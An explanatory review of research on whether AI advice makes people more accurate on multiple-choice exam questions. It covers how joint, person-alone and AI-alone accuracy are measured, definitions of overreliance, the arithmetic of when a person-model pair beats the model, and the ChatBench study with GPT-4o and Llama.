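# Does AI advice make people more accurate on exam-style questions?

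## What does it mean for AI advice to improve a person's answers?

AI-assisted question answering means answering questions with help from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers measure its effect by giving people questions with known answers and comparing how many they get right with and without the model. People usually score higher with the model than without it, but often lower than the model scores when it answers the same questions by itself.

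Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, put 396 exam-style questions to people and to chatbots. In one, a number rounded to the nearest hundred gives 500, and the task is to pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. The answer is 559, which rounds to 600. A person can answer the question alone, a researcher can give it directly to the chatbot, or the person can discuss it with the chatbot before choosing an answer.

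Accuracy over a set of questions can be measured in three ways. *Person-alone accuracy* is the share that people answer correctly without AI. *AI-alone accuracy* is the share that the model answers correctly with no person involved. *Joint accuracy* is the share that people answer correctly with the model's help. On high-school mathematics, people alone scored 41%, OpenAI's GPT-4o alone scored 85%, and people using GPT-4o scored 70% or 73%, depending on whether they first had to try each question themselves.

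Even the simplest of these scores depends on how researchers measure it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people on a mixed set of hard questions. Individuals averaged 43.5%, but the majority answer was right on 49.9% of questions, so a model must score higher to beat a small panel than to beat a single person.

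### The terms

The table defines the main terms. Its examples are based on a hypothetical test of 100 questions, on which a person alone gets 60 right and the model alone gets 80.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Joint accuracy is higher than person-alone accuracy | Joint accuracy is 70% |
| Complementarity (some papers say "synergy") | Joint accuracy is higher than both person-alone and AI-alone accuracy | Joint accuracy is 85% |
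| Substitution | The person hands in the model's answer, so joint accuracy approaches AI-alone accuracy | The person copies every answer and scores 80% |
| Overreliance | Accepting the model's answer when it is wrong | The person accepts 12 of the model's 20 wrong answers, a rate of 60% |
| Underreliance | Rejecting the model's answer when it is right | The person rejects 8 of the model's 80 right answers, a rate of 10% |

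A person who scores the same with AI advice as the model scores alone may have done more than copy the model's answers. If the model scores 80%, someone who corrects five of its errors and changes five of its right answers to wrong ones also scores 80%.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an earlier experiment that shows augmentation with and without complementarity. The experiment used the same procedure and participant pool for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds from photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Only the bird task produced complementarity, because people with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone, but the AI improved people's scores more on the hotel task, by 14 points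 compared with 9.

### Success or failure

Whether a result counts as a gain or a loss depends on the comparison. In the hotel result, AI advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but leaving the decision to them was still 4 points less accurate than using the AI's answers directly. In high-school mathematics, people with AI advice scored about 30 points higher than people alone but 12 to 15 points lower than GPT-4o alone.

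Most published experiments can show only whether people do better with AI than without it, not whether they do better than the AI alone, because they didn't measure the AI's own performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working without it. Only 171 of these included a score for the AI by itself.

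A score for the AI alone can also mislead, because it depends on how the model is made to answer. When Chang and colleagues made GPT-4o reply with a single letter, as many public rankings do, it scored only about 50% on the high-school questions. Compared with that score, people using the model would seem to have achieved complementarity. The 85% score comes from letting the model reply in its own words, which is much closer to what a chatbot user sees.

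The right comparison depends on the purpose. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation (improvement over the person alone) can be the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, since a person will be deciding anyway. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that people supervise and steer AI output in many deployments, while most benchmarks test the systems with no person present. If an employer keeps a checker to catch the model's mistakes, the checker improves accuracy only if the two together are more accurate than the model alone. For misuse, the person-alone baseline matters most. A model that improves an untrained person's performance in virology or chemistry does so whatever that person intends, and the improvement may be dangerous even if the person still performs much worse than the model.

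### Counting reliance

Overreliance and underreliance can both do harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an AI's accurate diagnosis, which could kill the patient. The two errors are harder to count than to define, and researchers count them in more than one way.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten considered only the advice and the final answer, and counted a wrong answer after wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten used a stricter definition that also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. Under this definition, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also adopts, a person overrelies only if they start with the right answer and abandon it for wrong advice. If the person and the AI already agree, the final answer can't be used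 to tell whether the person relied on the AI.

The two counts can differ a lot. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 questions. The person's first answer is right on ten of them and matches the model's mistake on the other ten. After seeing the advice, the person switches to the model's answer on four of the questions they had right and keeps all ten wrong answers. The loose count gives 14 out of 20, or 70%, while the strict count gives 4 out of 10, or 40%. Overreliance rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers counted the same thing.

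*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to judging reliance by outcomes. If someone has no idea of the answer and their adviser is usually right, accepting the advice is sensible, and it seems odd to call that choice inappropriate when the advice turns out to be wrong. The paper would instead call reliance appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. A person who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time has an overreliance rate of 100% but a joint accuracy of 90%, perhaps far above what they could manage alone. An overreliance rate therefore means little without the person's accuracy both alone and with the AI.

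An AI's stated confidence might help people decide when to accept its advice, if the AI is right more often when it is more confident. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Someone who claims to be 80% sure on each of 50 questions and gets 40 right is well calibrated. The model that Xu and colleagues tested reported similar confidence on its right and wrong answers, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions a person should answer instead.

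*Oracle selection* is a hypothetical method that picks the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it, so its score is the ceiling for any method that chooses between their two answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), panels of three people scored 62.5% and the model 65.3%, but they failed on different questions, and oracle selection would have scored more than ten points above either. Xu and colleagues found less room for improvement, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of their questions. A conversation could in principle score higher than oracle selection, since, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) observes, a person and an AI may settle on an option that neither proposed at first.

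### Why exam questions, and what they leave out

Exam questions come with an answer key, so researchers can mark thousands of responses without a panel of judges. Developers already score their models on such questions, so researchers can compare people's scores with the models' scores. They also know the score to expect from guessing, which is 25% with four options. A person who scores 28% has therefore shown very little knowledge.

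Several of the studies draw on MMLU, a test that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on the results of strong exam candidates and partly on educated guesses.

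The best version of GPT-3, once the leading model, scored 43.9% on MMLU. According to Stanford HAI, frontier models now meet or exceed the human baseline on that test, and by early 2026 the top 15 models all scored at least 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question. A model that scores close to 100% leaves almost no room for complementarity, because the person and the model together can barely do better than the model alone. For this reason, Xu and colleagues did not try to combine answers on one set of factual questions, where the model alone had scored 98.3%.

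The answer key can also be wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test contains an error, such as an unclear question, two correct options or a wrong key. The experts found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Some law and accounting questions are also based on US rules but don't specify the country. A wrong key distorts measures of reliance as well as accuracy, because a person who rightly rejects the model's answer counts as underreliant if that answer matches the key's mistake. Chang and colleagues kept only questions that had passed both this recheck and their own.

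Multiple-choice questions would have limits even if every answer key were perfect. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that the format tests whether a model can recognise a good answer, which is a different skill from producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the same criticism. A single correct option also suits questions of judgement poorly, including many moral questions. People seldom use chatbots for tasks that resemble multiple choice, either. Balepur and colleagues estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. Results from exam questions are therefore much stronger evidence about questions with one checkable answer than about tasks such as drafting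 a letter or planning a project.

### How the studies differ in design

In some experiments, people are simply shown the advice on a screen. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on a test set of 122. When advice is displayed this way, everyone gets the same information, so differences in the results come from how people respond to it. A chat is closer to ordinary use, but people must also decide what to ask and may leave out something the model needs. A low score for the person and model together could then come from a poor question, a poor reply or a poor decision about the reply.

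It also matters when people see the AI's advice. In an *answer-first* study, the person answers alone, then sees the advice and can revise. In a *direct-to-AI* study, the person has the AI from the start. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 were answer-first and 4 gave the advice from the start, with some doing both. Answer-first studies can record every change of mind, which is necessary for the strict count of overreliance. But committing to an answer may make people think harder or defend what they wrote, and many people with access to a chatbot would ask it before answering. Direct-to-AI studies avoid these problems but don't record what each person would have answered alone.

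Fifteen of the 22 experiments used a real AI system, and seven used a simulated one whose advice the researchers scripted. Scripting lets researchers include as many errors as they need to study overreliance, whereas a model that answers 97 out of 100 questions correctly gives them only three chances to observe it. But scripted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real model's, and because the researchers choose the error rate, the joint accuracy does not predict what people would score with any actual product. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded such "Wizard-of-Oz" set-ups from their 2026 analysis.

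Some studies require people to use the AI. Chang and colleagues, for example, had participants send the chatbot at least one message per question, so the joint score reflects contact with the model. When use is optional, joint accuracy depends on both how much the AI helps and how many people ask it for help. Joint accuracy is then a better measure of what happens when an organisation simply makes a tool available, but it shows less clearly what the tool can do.

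Paying participants for correct answers gives them a reason to care about being right. Chang and colleagues added $0.10 per correct answer to a $5.00 fee, after trial runs in which accuracy was only about 3 percentage points higher with the bonus. But a bonus this small does not reproduce the stakes of a medical or legal decision. Raees and Papangelis report that people rely less on wrong advice when being right is worth much more to them than the effort of checking.

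Twenty of the 22 experiments used laypeople, mostly crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Laypeople are quick to recruit in large numbers, and they suit questions about what an untrained person can do with AI. Their results are a poor guide to how a physician would treat advice about medicine, since an expert starts with higher person-alone accuracy and may know the model's typical errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did, but the comparison is across experiments with different tasks, so something other than the kind of participant may explain the difference.

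## When can a person and a model together beat both, and when is it better to defer?

A person answering with a model's help can correct some of its errors, but they can also change some of its right answers to wrong ones. They score higher than the model alone only if they make more corrections than new errors.

### The arithmetic of joint accuracy

Let *p* be the share of questions the model answers correctly. Let *a* be the share of those questions that the assisted person also gets right, and *b* the share they get right among the questions where the model is wrong. Then:

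joint accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The first term counts the model's right answers that the person keeps, and the second counts the model's errors that the person corrects. The formula only adds up these two kinds of right answer, so it holds in any study, whatever people were thinking when they answered. The pair beats the model when (1 − *p*)*b*, the share of all questions on which the person corrects an error, is larger than *p*(1 − *a*), the share on which they change a right answer to a wrong one. Solving for *p* shows that the pair beats the model only if *p* is below *b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*).

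Suppose a person keeps 95% of the model's right answers and corrects 30% of its errors, so *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.30. The threshold is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. With a model that scores 60%, the person keeps 57 right answers out of every 100 questions and corrects 12 errors, for a score of 69%. With a model that scores 90%, the person keeps 85.5 right answers and corrects 3 errors, for a score of 88.5%, which is below the model's own 90%. The person corrects the same share of errors in both cases, but the better model makes fewer errors to correct and gives more right answers that the person might wrongly change.

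| Model alone | Pair, if *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.30 | Share of errors the person must correct to equal the model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 82% | 20% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 45% |
| 95% | 91.8% | 95% |

If the model scores much above 95%, someone who spoils 5% of its right answers can't match it even by correcting every error. Doubling *b* from 0.30 to 0.60 raises the threshold from 86% to 92%, but keeping *b* at 0.30 and spoiling only 1% of right answers instead of 5% raises it to 97%. Someone who works with a strong model therefore gains more from avoiding needless overrides than from catching more errors.

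These quantities are closely related to the two reliance errors. When a question has one correct option, 1 − *a* is the underreliance rate, since anyone who rejects the right answer ends up wrong. But *b* can be lower than 1 minus the overreliance rate, because a person can reject the model's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. On a four-option question, a person who rejects 90% of the model's wrong answers and then guesses among the other three options corrects only 30% of the model's errors.

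Values of *a* and *b* measured with one model can't be assumed to hold for the next. A stronger model gets the easier questions right, so its remaining errors tend to fall on harder questions, where a person is also less likely to know the answer. If *b* drops from 0.30 to 0.10 while *a* stays at 0.95, the threshold falls from 86% to 67%. People may also trust the stronger model more, which would raise *a* but could lower *b* further.

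The formula can also be used backwards, to estimate from published scores how often people missed questions that the model got right alone. In high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 85% alone, and people using it scored 73% in the better of the two conditions that Chang and colleagues ran. If those people corrected none of its errors, they missed 14% of the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly when asked directly (1 − 73/85). That is the minimum, because the share rises with each error they corrected. If they corrected 30% of its errors, they missed about 19%. The formula doesn't show whether they rejected a right answer or described the problem so poorly that the chatbot never gave one.

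### Why different errors matter more than equal skill

A person can correct a model's error only if they know something that the model gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* defines *opportunity* as the share of questions that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, and *risk* as the share that the model gets right and the person gets wrong. Both describe the person's and the model's answers before anyone combines them.

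Oracle selection, the imaginary perfect chooser, gets a question right whenever the person or the model does. Its accuracy therefore equals the model's accuracy plus the opportunity, and also the person's accuracy plus the risk. Its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

The table shows two invented people, Ana and Ben, who each answer 100 questions that a model also answers. The model scores 70 in both cases.

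| | Both right | Only the person right (opportunity) | Only the model right (risk) | Neither right | Person alone | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 70 | 75 |
| Ben | 35 | 20 | 35 | 10 | 55 | 90 |

Ana is as accurate as the model, but she gets nearly the same questions wrong, so a perfect chooser gains only 5 points from her. Ben is much less accurate, but the chooser gains 20 points from him because he knows the answer to 20 of the 30 questions that the model gets wrong. The same paper measures how much errors overlap by comparing the share of questions that both get wrong with the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For Ana and the model, the expected share is 30% of 30%, or 9%, and the actual share is 25%. The extra 16 points reduce both the opportunity and the risk from 21% to 5%.

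Ben's case shows how hard it can be to get close to the oracle's score. He and the model disagree on 55 questions where one of them is right, and the model is right on 35 of those. Tossing a coin at each disagreement would score 62.5, worse than always using the model's answers. To beat the model, Ben has to keep more of his own 20 right answers than he loses of the model's 35, so he needs some way to tell when his answer is the right one. On the paper's 3,957 real questions, the balance was closer for one of the models tested, with an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5%.

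### How far apart can the two accuracies be?

When a person and a model make different errors, combining their answers can help even if one is less skilled than the other, but only up to a point. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how large the gap in skill can be before combining stops helping, and tested the result on pictures.

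They took 1,200 photographs of objects and animals in 16 categories, such as chairs, bears and boats, and distorted each at four strengths to make 4,800 images. A group of 145 people classified the images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs classified the same images. Nobody saw anyone else's answer. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two programs, or one of each, based on how confident each was and how closely their judgements tended to agree.

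Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a person paired with a program could beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs, whereas most studies of AI advice compare the mixed pair with one person and one program. Mixed pairs beat both only within a "relatively narrow band" of accuracy differences, where the person and the program performed at similar levels. Within that band, a program that was less accurate than a person sometimes improved that person's answers more than a second person did.

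The width of the band depended on how closely the two sets of judgements were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that they are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together exactly. The correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two programs. If the correlation between a person and a program had been zero, the band would have been wider but still limited.

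Confidence ratings helped too, particularly on difficult images. When two answers conflict, the answers alone give little basis for choosing between them. At the heaviest distortion, a mixed pair scored 63.6% when the statistical model used only the two answers, and 74.8% when it also used both confidence scores and the categories each partner tended to confuse.

Language models and exam questions may behave differently from image programs and blurred pictures, so the width of the band doesn't carry over, but the lower correlation between errors in pairs of a person and a model does seem to. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the correlation between people's and language models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies, so a panel of people was a better source of different answers than a second model. But lower correlation doesn't guarantee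 much room for improvement. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) found complementarity of only about 3–4% in its experiment, and attributes this partly to how few questions only one partner could answer.

### Where different errors come from

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a person and an AI make different errors. One may have information that the other lacks, as when a doctor has talked to the patient and the AI has only the scan. Or both may have the same information but differ in what they can do with it. They tested each explanation in an experiment where people answered before seeing the AI's advice.

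The first experiment tested the effect of giving people information the AI lacked. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from an AI that had each house's address, size and number of rooms. Half of the participants also saw a photograph of the house. The AI alone was off by $163,080 on average. People with the AI but no photograph were off by $160,095, an improvement that could be due to chance. People with both the AI and the photograph were off by $148,009, a clear improvement on the AI alone, even though people with the photograph but no AI were off by $200,510.

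The second experiment was about ability and used distorted images from the same collection as Steyvers and colleagues. Hemmer and colleagues trained an ordinary program in the usual way and a complementary program to do well on images that people found hard. They chose 15 images on which both programs scored 73%. People scored about 70% alone, 75% with the ordinary program and 85% with the complementary one. On the full set of test images, the complementary program was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 66% compared with 73%. It helped people more on the chosen images because its mistakes were on images that people could identify themselves.

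People also used 89% of the available opportunity with the complementary program, compared with 58% with the ordinary one. People can easily reject a wrong answer on an easy image. This helps explain why a strong model's remaining errors are so troublesome on exam questions, where the person may not notice them. Exam questions also tend to put all the relevant information in the text, which the model can read as well as the person can. The person then rarely has private information like the photograph, so any complementarity has to come from differences in knowledge or skill.

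Hemmer and colleagues also allow for gains beyond oracle selection. In their worked example, an AI gets 13 of 25 decisions wrong and a person gets 15 wrong, with 5 errors in common. Oracle selection, or choosing perfectly between their answers, would leave only those 5 errors. The hypothetical team makes 9 errors. It corrects 3 of the AI's errors by using the person's right answer, and through discussion it solves 3 of the 5 problems that neither could solve alone, but it also gets 2 decisions wrong that the AI got right. Overall, the team makes 4 fewer errors than the AI. Reporting only this net gain would hide the three separate effects.

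### When to override the model on a single question

To maximise accuracy, a person whose answer differs from the model's should override the model only if, in cases where the two disagree, their own answer is more likely to be right than the model's.

A person can be right on most questions and still be wrong most of the time when they disagree with a model. Suppose a question has two options, the person is 80% sure of their answer, and the model is right on 90% of questions like this one. If their errors are unrelated, then in 100 such cases only the person is right in 8 and only the model is right in 18. The person is therefore right in just 31% of the 26 cases where they disagree. Their 80% confidence was reasonable before they saw the model's answer, but it isn't a good enough reason to override a more reliable model.

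When errors are related, even perfect calibration may not be enough to apply the rule. Someone who is well calibrated at 80% on 50 two-option questions gets 40 right. Suppose the model agrees with them on 40 of the questions, and they are right on 38 of those. They are then right on only two of the ten where the model disagrees. Their 80% confidence was accurate over all 50 questions but far too high for the ten on which they had to choose between their own answer and the model's.

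In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved a general result of this kind for two-option questions. It covers every fixed rule that turns the partners' calibrated confidence into a single answer, such as averaging or going with whoever is more confident. Essentially, the only rules that never score below the *less* accurate partner, whatever the questions, are those that always follow the same partner, with an exception when another partner is completely certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a partner who is right 95% of the time at that confidence may be right less often when the other disagrees.

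The theorem concerns guarantees over every possible set of questions, so it doesn't show that averaging or following the more confident partner usually fails. To do better safely, according to Peng and colleagues, a person needs either to know that the partners' errors are independent or to have past results that show who tends to be right when they disagree. A user with neither can still give one partner the final say and let the other step in only for obvious mistakes. For example, the person might override the model when it has misread a number in an exam question or made an arithmetic error that they can check.

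New models and unfamiliar subjects make the problem harder, since nobody yet knows how good the advice is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person making a numerical forecast can be sure of improving it without knowing exactly how accurate the AI is. The person needs to believe that the AI's forecasts have some minimum relationship with the truth. If the AI's errors also tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's, or are unrelated to them, a cautious adjustment towards what the AI adds is sure to help. If both tend to err in the same direction, the guarantee requires a better AI or a worse forecaster.

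Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models on questions about future events and social science experiments. People and models erred in the same direction, which makes it harder to improve accuracy by combining their forecasts. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced this overlap but didn't reliably remove it. The forecasts were numerical rather than multiple-choice, and the comparison was with the person alone, so the result concerns augmentation (beating the person) rather than complementarity (beating both the person and the model).

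People can also become overconfident if they don't notice that the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent flags mean an 83.1% chance. If the AI merely repeats the doctor's evidence, the chance stays at 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the second flag as independent will be far too confident.

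In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, seeing the AI's advice never makes an ideal reasoner less accurate. It can make someone who counts shared evidence twice less accurate, depending on how much of the AI's information they already have. If this overlap is below half, even a weak AI helps them. If it is somewhat higher, a weak AI makes them worse, and the pair is more accurate than either alone only when the AI's skill is within a certain range. With an overlap of 67%, for example, their formulas give a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 times the precision of the person's own information. Above that range, the AI does better alone. With a very high overlap, the pair is never better than both. As AI improves, the model predicts that the AI alone will eventually be most accurate in all of these cases, unless people also get better at using its advice.

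### Is it better always to defer?

If a person can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong, and the model is more accurate than they are, the most accurate policy is to accept every answer. Ben would score 70 this way rather than 55. He would also replace a right answer with a wrong one on 20 questions, and each of those counts as overreliance even under the strict definition, although he has no better policy. He could avoid those 20 errors only if he knew which they were. Rejecting some of the model's answers at random would lose him more right answers than it saved.

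*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* concludes that when the AI is more accurate than the person, people can improve simply by always following it. This raises the question of why they should be involved at all, unless law or ethics requires it. There are three main arguments against always deferring.

First, someone who always defers can't catch the model's mistakes. Their agreement isn't evidence that an answer is right, because they would have agreed with any answer. The reason to defer is the model's accuracy on the kind of question being asked, which can change with a new version or a new subject. If nobody answers independently, people may not notice the change.

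Second, deference spreads the same errors to everyone. Suppose three people each get 70% of a set of two-option questions right, with unrelated errors. Their majority answer is right 78.4% of the time. If they all copy a model that scores 75%, each person does better individually, but their majority answer is then right only 75% of the time. Advice can have part of this effect even when people are free to reject it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, unassisted panels were right on 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong, compared with 20.6% for panels that saw three candidate answers from the model. It isn't known whether participants were assigned at random, so the advice may not explain the whole difference.

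The third argument is that a student who copies every answer may score well today but be no better at the subject next month, and a professional who does so may lose the skill needed to catch an obvious mistake. A single test score can't measure these effects because it counts only the answers given that day.

Someone who favours deferring to the model can accept all three arguments as reasons for people to keep thinking independently, but deny that they justify handing in less accurate answers. A person could write down their own answer, submit the model's, and send any disagreements to someone else for review. An organisation could test people and the model separately on a sample of questions, which would also provide the record of past disagreements that Peng and colleagues say is needed. Students could practise without the model and use it only when the answer itself matters.

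The reply is sound on accuracy, but somebody still has to do the unaided work. That uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save, and people may not try very hard if they know their answer won't count. Whether to defer also depends on the person's role. If they only need the right answer and the model has a much better record than they do, it makes sense to defer unless they can verify that the model made a mistake. That policy is much harder to defend for a reviewer whose job is to find the model's errors, or for a panel whose value lies in its members disagreeing.

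## What happens when people take exam questions to a chatbot?

Someone who accepts every answer from a model will match its solo score only if the model receives the same questions that researchers tested it on. In a chat, the user decides what to type, and may shorten the question, leave out the answer options or ask about something slightly different. *ChatBench*, the source of the high-school mathematics scores given earlier, shows how much this changes the results.

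### How ChatBench worked

Chang and colleagues took 396 questions from five MMLU subjects: elementary, high-school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios. They tested GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

For the main study, the researchers recruited 650 workers in the US through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They preregistered the study, filing their planned comparisons in advance. Each participant was randomly assigned one subject area, one of the two models and one of two conditions, answer-first or direct-to-AI. Everyone answered 3 questions alone and 9 with an unnamed "AI Chatbot", which answer-first participants could open only after trying the question themselves.

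Participants in ChatBench couldn't copy and paste the question, so they had to type their own messages. Chang and colleagues did this to keep people from using other tools and to imitate someone who has a question in mind rather than on a page. But a student with a practice exam open on a laptop can paste in the whole question, which gives the model the same input it gets when researchers test it alone. ChatBench probably underestimates how well that student would do with a strong model.

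To measure AI-alone accuracy, the researchers asked each model every question 50 times with each of several methods. *Letter-only* methods made the model reply with just A, B, C or D. The *free-text* method gave it the question and options with no other instructions, and GPT-4o then extracted the answer from the reply.

### The overall scores

The table averages the published scores over the five subjects, giving each subject equal weight.

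| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 58% |
| Model alone, letter-only (after five sample questions) | 69% | 38% |
| Model alone, free-text | 85% | 61% |
| People with the model, direct-to-AI | 75% | 67% |
| People with the model, answer-first | 75% | 70% |

People using GPT-4o scored about 20 points higher than people alone, but 10 points lower than GPT-4o's free-text score. People using Llama gained only about 10 points, but scored 6 to 9 points higher than Llama alone. These are averages, and results varied widely by exam subject. In one subject, people scored slightly lower with Llama than without it.

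The gap between the two models was much smaller when people used them than when the models answered alone. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama in Chang and colleagues' free-text test, but people using GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people using Llama in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 points higher in the answer-first condition. Users therefore got between a fifth and just over a third of the stronger model's advantage. Someone choosing a chatbot for a phone might reasonably accept a small model that runs on the device, even if its benchmark scores are far lower.

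A model's accuracy on a question was also a weak guide to how accurately people answered it with the model's help. The correlation was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. Some of the mismatch is noise, because only a handful of people answered each question with each model. But when Chang and colleagues simulated the same number of answers from users who had exactly the model's accuracy on every question, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise explains only a small part of the mismatch.

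The model's accuracy predicted people's improvement on a question even less well, with a correlation of about 0.27. A formula that combined person-alone and AI-alone accuracy did better, with correlations of 0.55 when people answered first and 0.63 when they went directly to the AI, but still left much of the variation unexplained. An employer who tests staff and a model separately can't reliably predict from those scores how well the staff will do with the model.

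### How the choice of AI-alone score can decide the result

Across the ten combinations of subject and model, the letter-only score differed from joint accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and the free-text score by an average of 10. Which score a study uses can also determine whether it finds complementarity, as the high-school mathematics scores showed.

In elementary mathematics, people scored 78% alone and 90% to 92% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 74% when it answered with only a letter, so by that measure people working with it did much better than either did alone. But it scored 99% when it answered in free text, which makes it look as if working with people lowered its score by 7 to 9 points.

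The same pattern holds across the study's 20 comparisons, which cover five subjects, two models and two conditions. Joint accuracy was significantly higher than both person-alone and AI-alone accuracy in 8 of the 20 with the letter-only score that follows five sample questions, and in none with the free-text score. People using Llama did beat both on average, as the table shows, but their advantage over both was not statistically significant in any single subject.

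Requiring GPT-4o to reply with a single letter reduced its accuracy most in mathematics, probably because it couldn't write out its calculations. Hardly any chatbot user would impose this restriction, so scoring free-text answers gives a fairer baseline for a study of chatbots.

Even free-text scores depend on details that users may not reproduce. The model is given the answer options, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* found that models can often pick the right option on popular tests without seeing the question. A user who describes the problem but not the options removes those clues. The test also uses a single wording of each question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that models with nearly equal scores on one wording can differ in how reliably they answer the same questions in other wordings. Researchers also usually test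 models through an interface for programmers (API) rather than the chatbot that the public uses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that scores from the first are not a reliable guide to scores from the second.

When a study claims complementarity, it therefore helps to check how the model answered on its own. If it had to give only a letter on questions that need working out, the finding may disappear in a fairer test that lets the model work through them first.

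### How often the chatbot changed people's answers

In the answer-first condition, people using the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong first answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones.

Suppose someone starts with 50 right answers out of 100. At these rates they correct 27 of the 50 wrong answers and spoil 5 of the 50 right ones, so they finish with 72. If *s* is the share they get right at first, the final share is:

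0.90*s* + 0.54(1 − *s*)

| Right before the chat | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43 points | 2 points | 61% |
| 50% | 27 points | 5 points | 72% |
| 80% | 11 points | 8 points | 83% |
| 90% | 5 points | 9 points | 86% |

People who start with low accuracy gain most in this calculation simply because they have more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to spoil. Above a starting accuracy of about 84%, the chatbot would spoil more answers than it corrected.

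That break-even point doesn't show that AI advice would hurt strong students, because the 54% and 10% are averages over both models and all five subjects, and someone who starts at 90% may be much better than average at rejecting bad advice. The rates also vary with the model. By the formula, people who scored 41% alone on high-school mathematics should reach 69%, but they reached 73% with GPT-4o.

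Some people might have corrected themselves just by thinking again, and the study had no group that tried each question twice without AI. But in one of the trial runs, 63 of the 66 answers that changed from wrong to right matched the chatbot's answer, so most of the corrections seem to have come from the chatbot.

### Where the right answers went missing

People using GPT-4o scored 10 points lower, even though the model could answer so many of the questions correctly. They may have rejected its right answers or never received them. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label every conversation by what the user asked first, whether the model's answers were right and what the user finally chose.

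Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, meaning that the user typed a near-exact version of the question, the model answered and the user submitted that answer.

In more than 300 conversations, users of GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text attempts. The model gave the user the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. In the 116 conversations of this kind with Llama, the model gave the right answer in 23%, no clear answer in 34% and a wrong answer in 43%.

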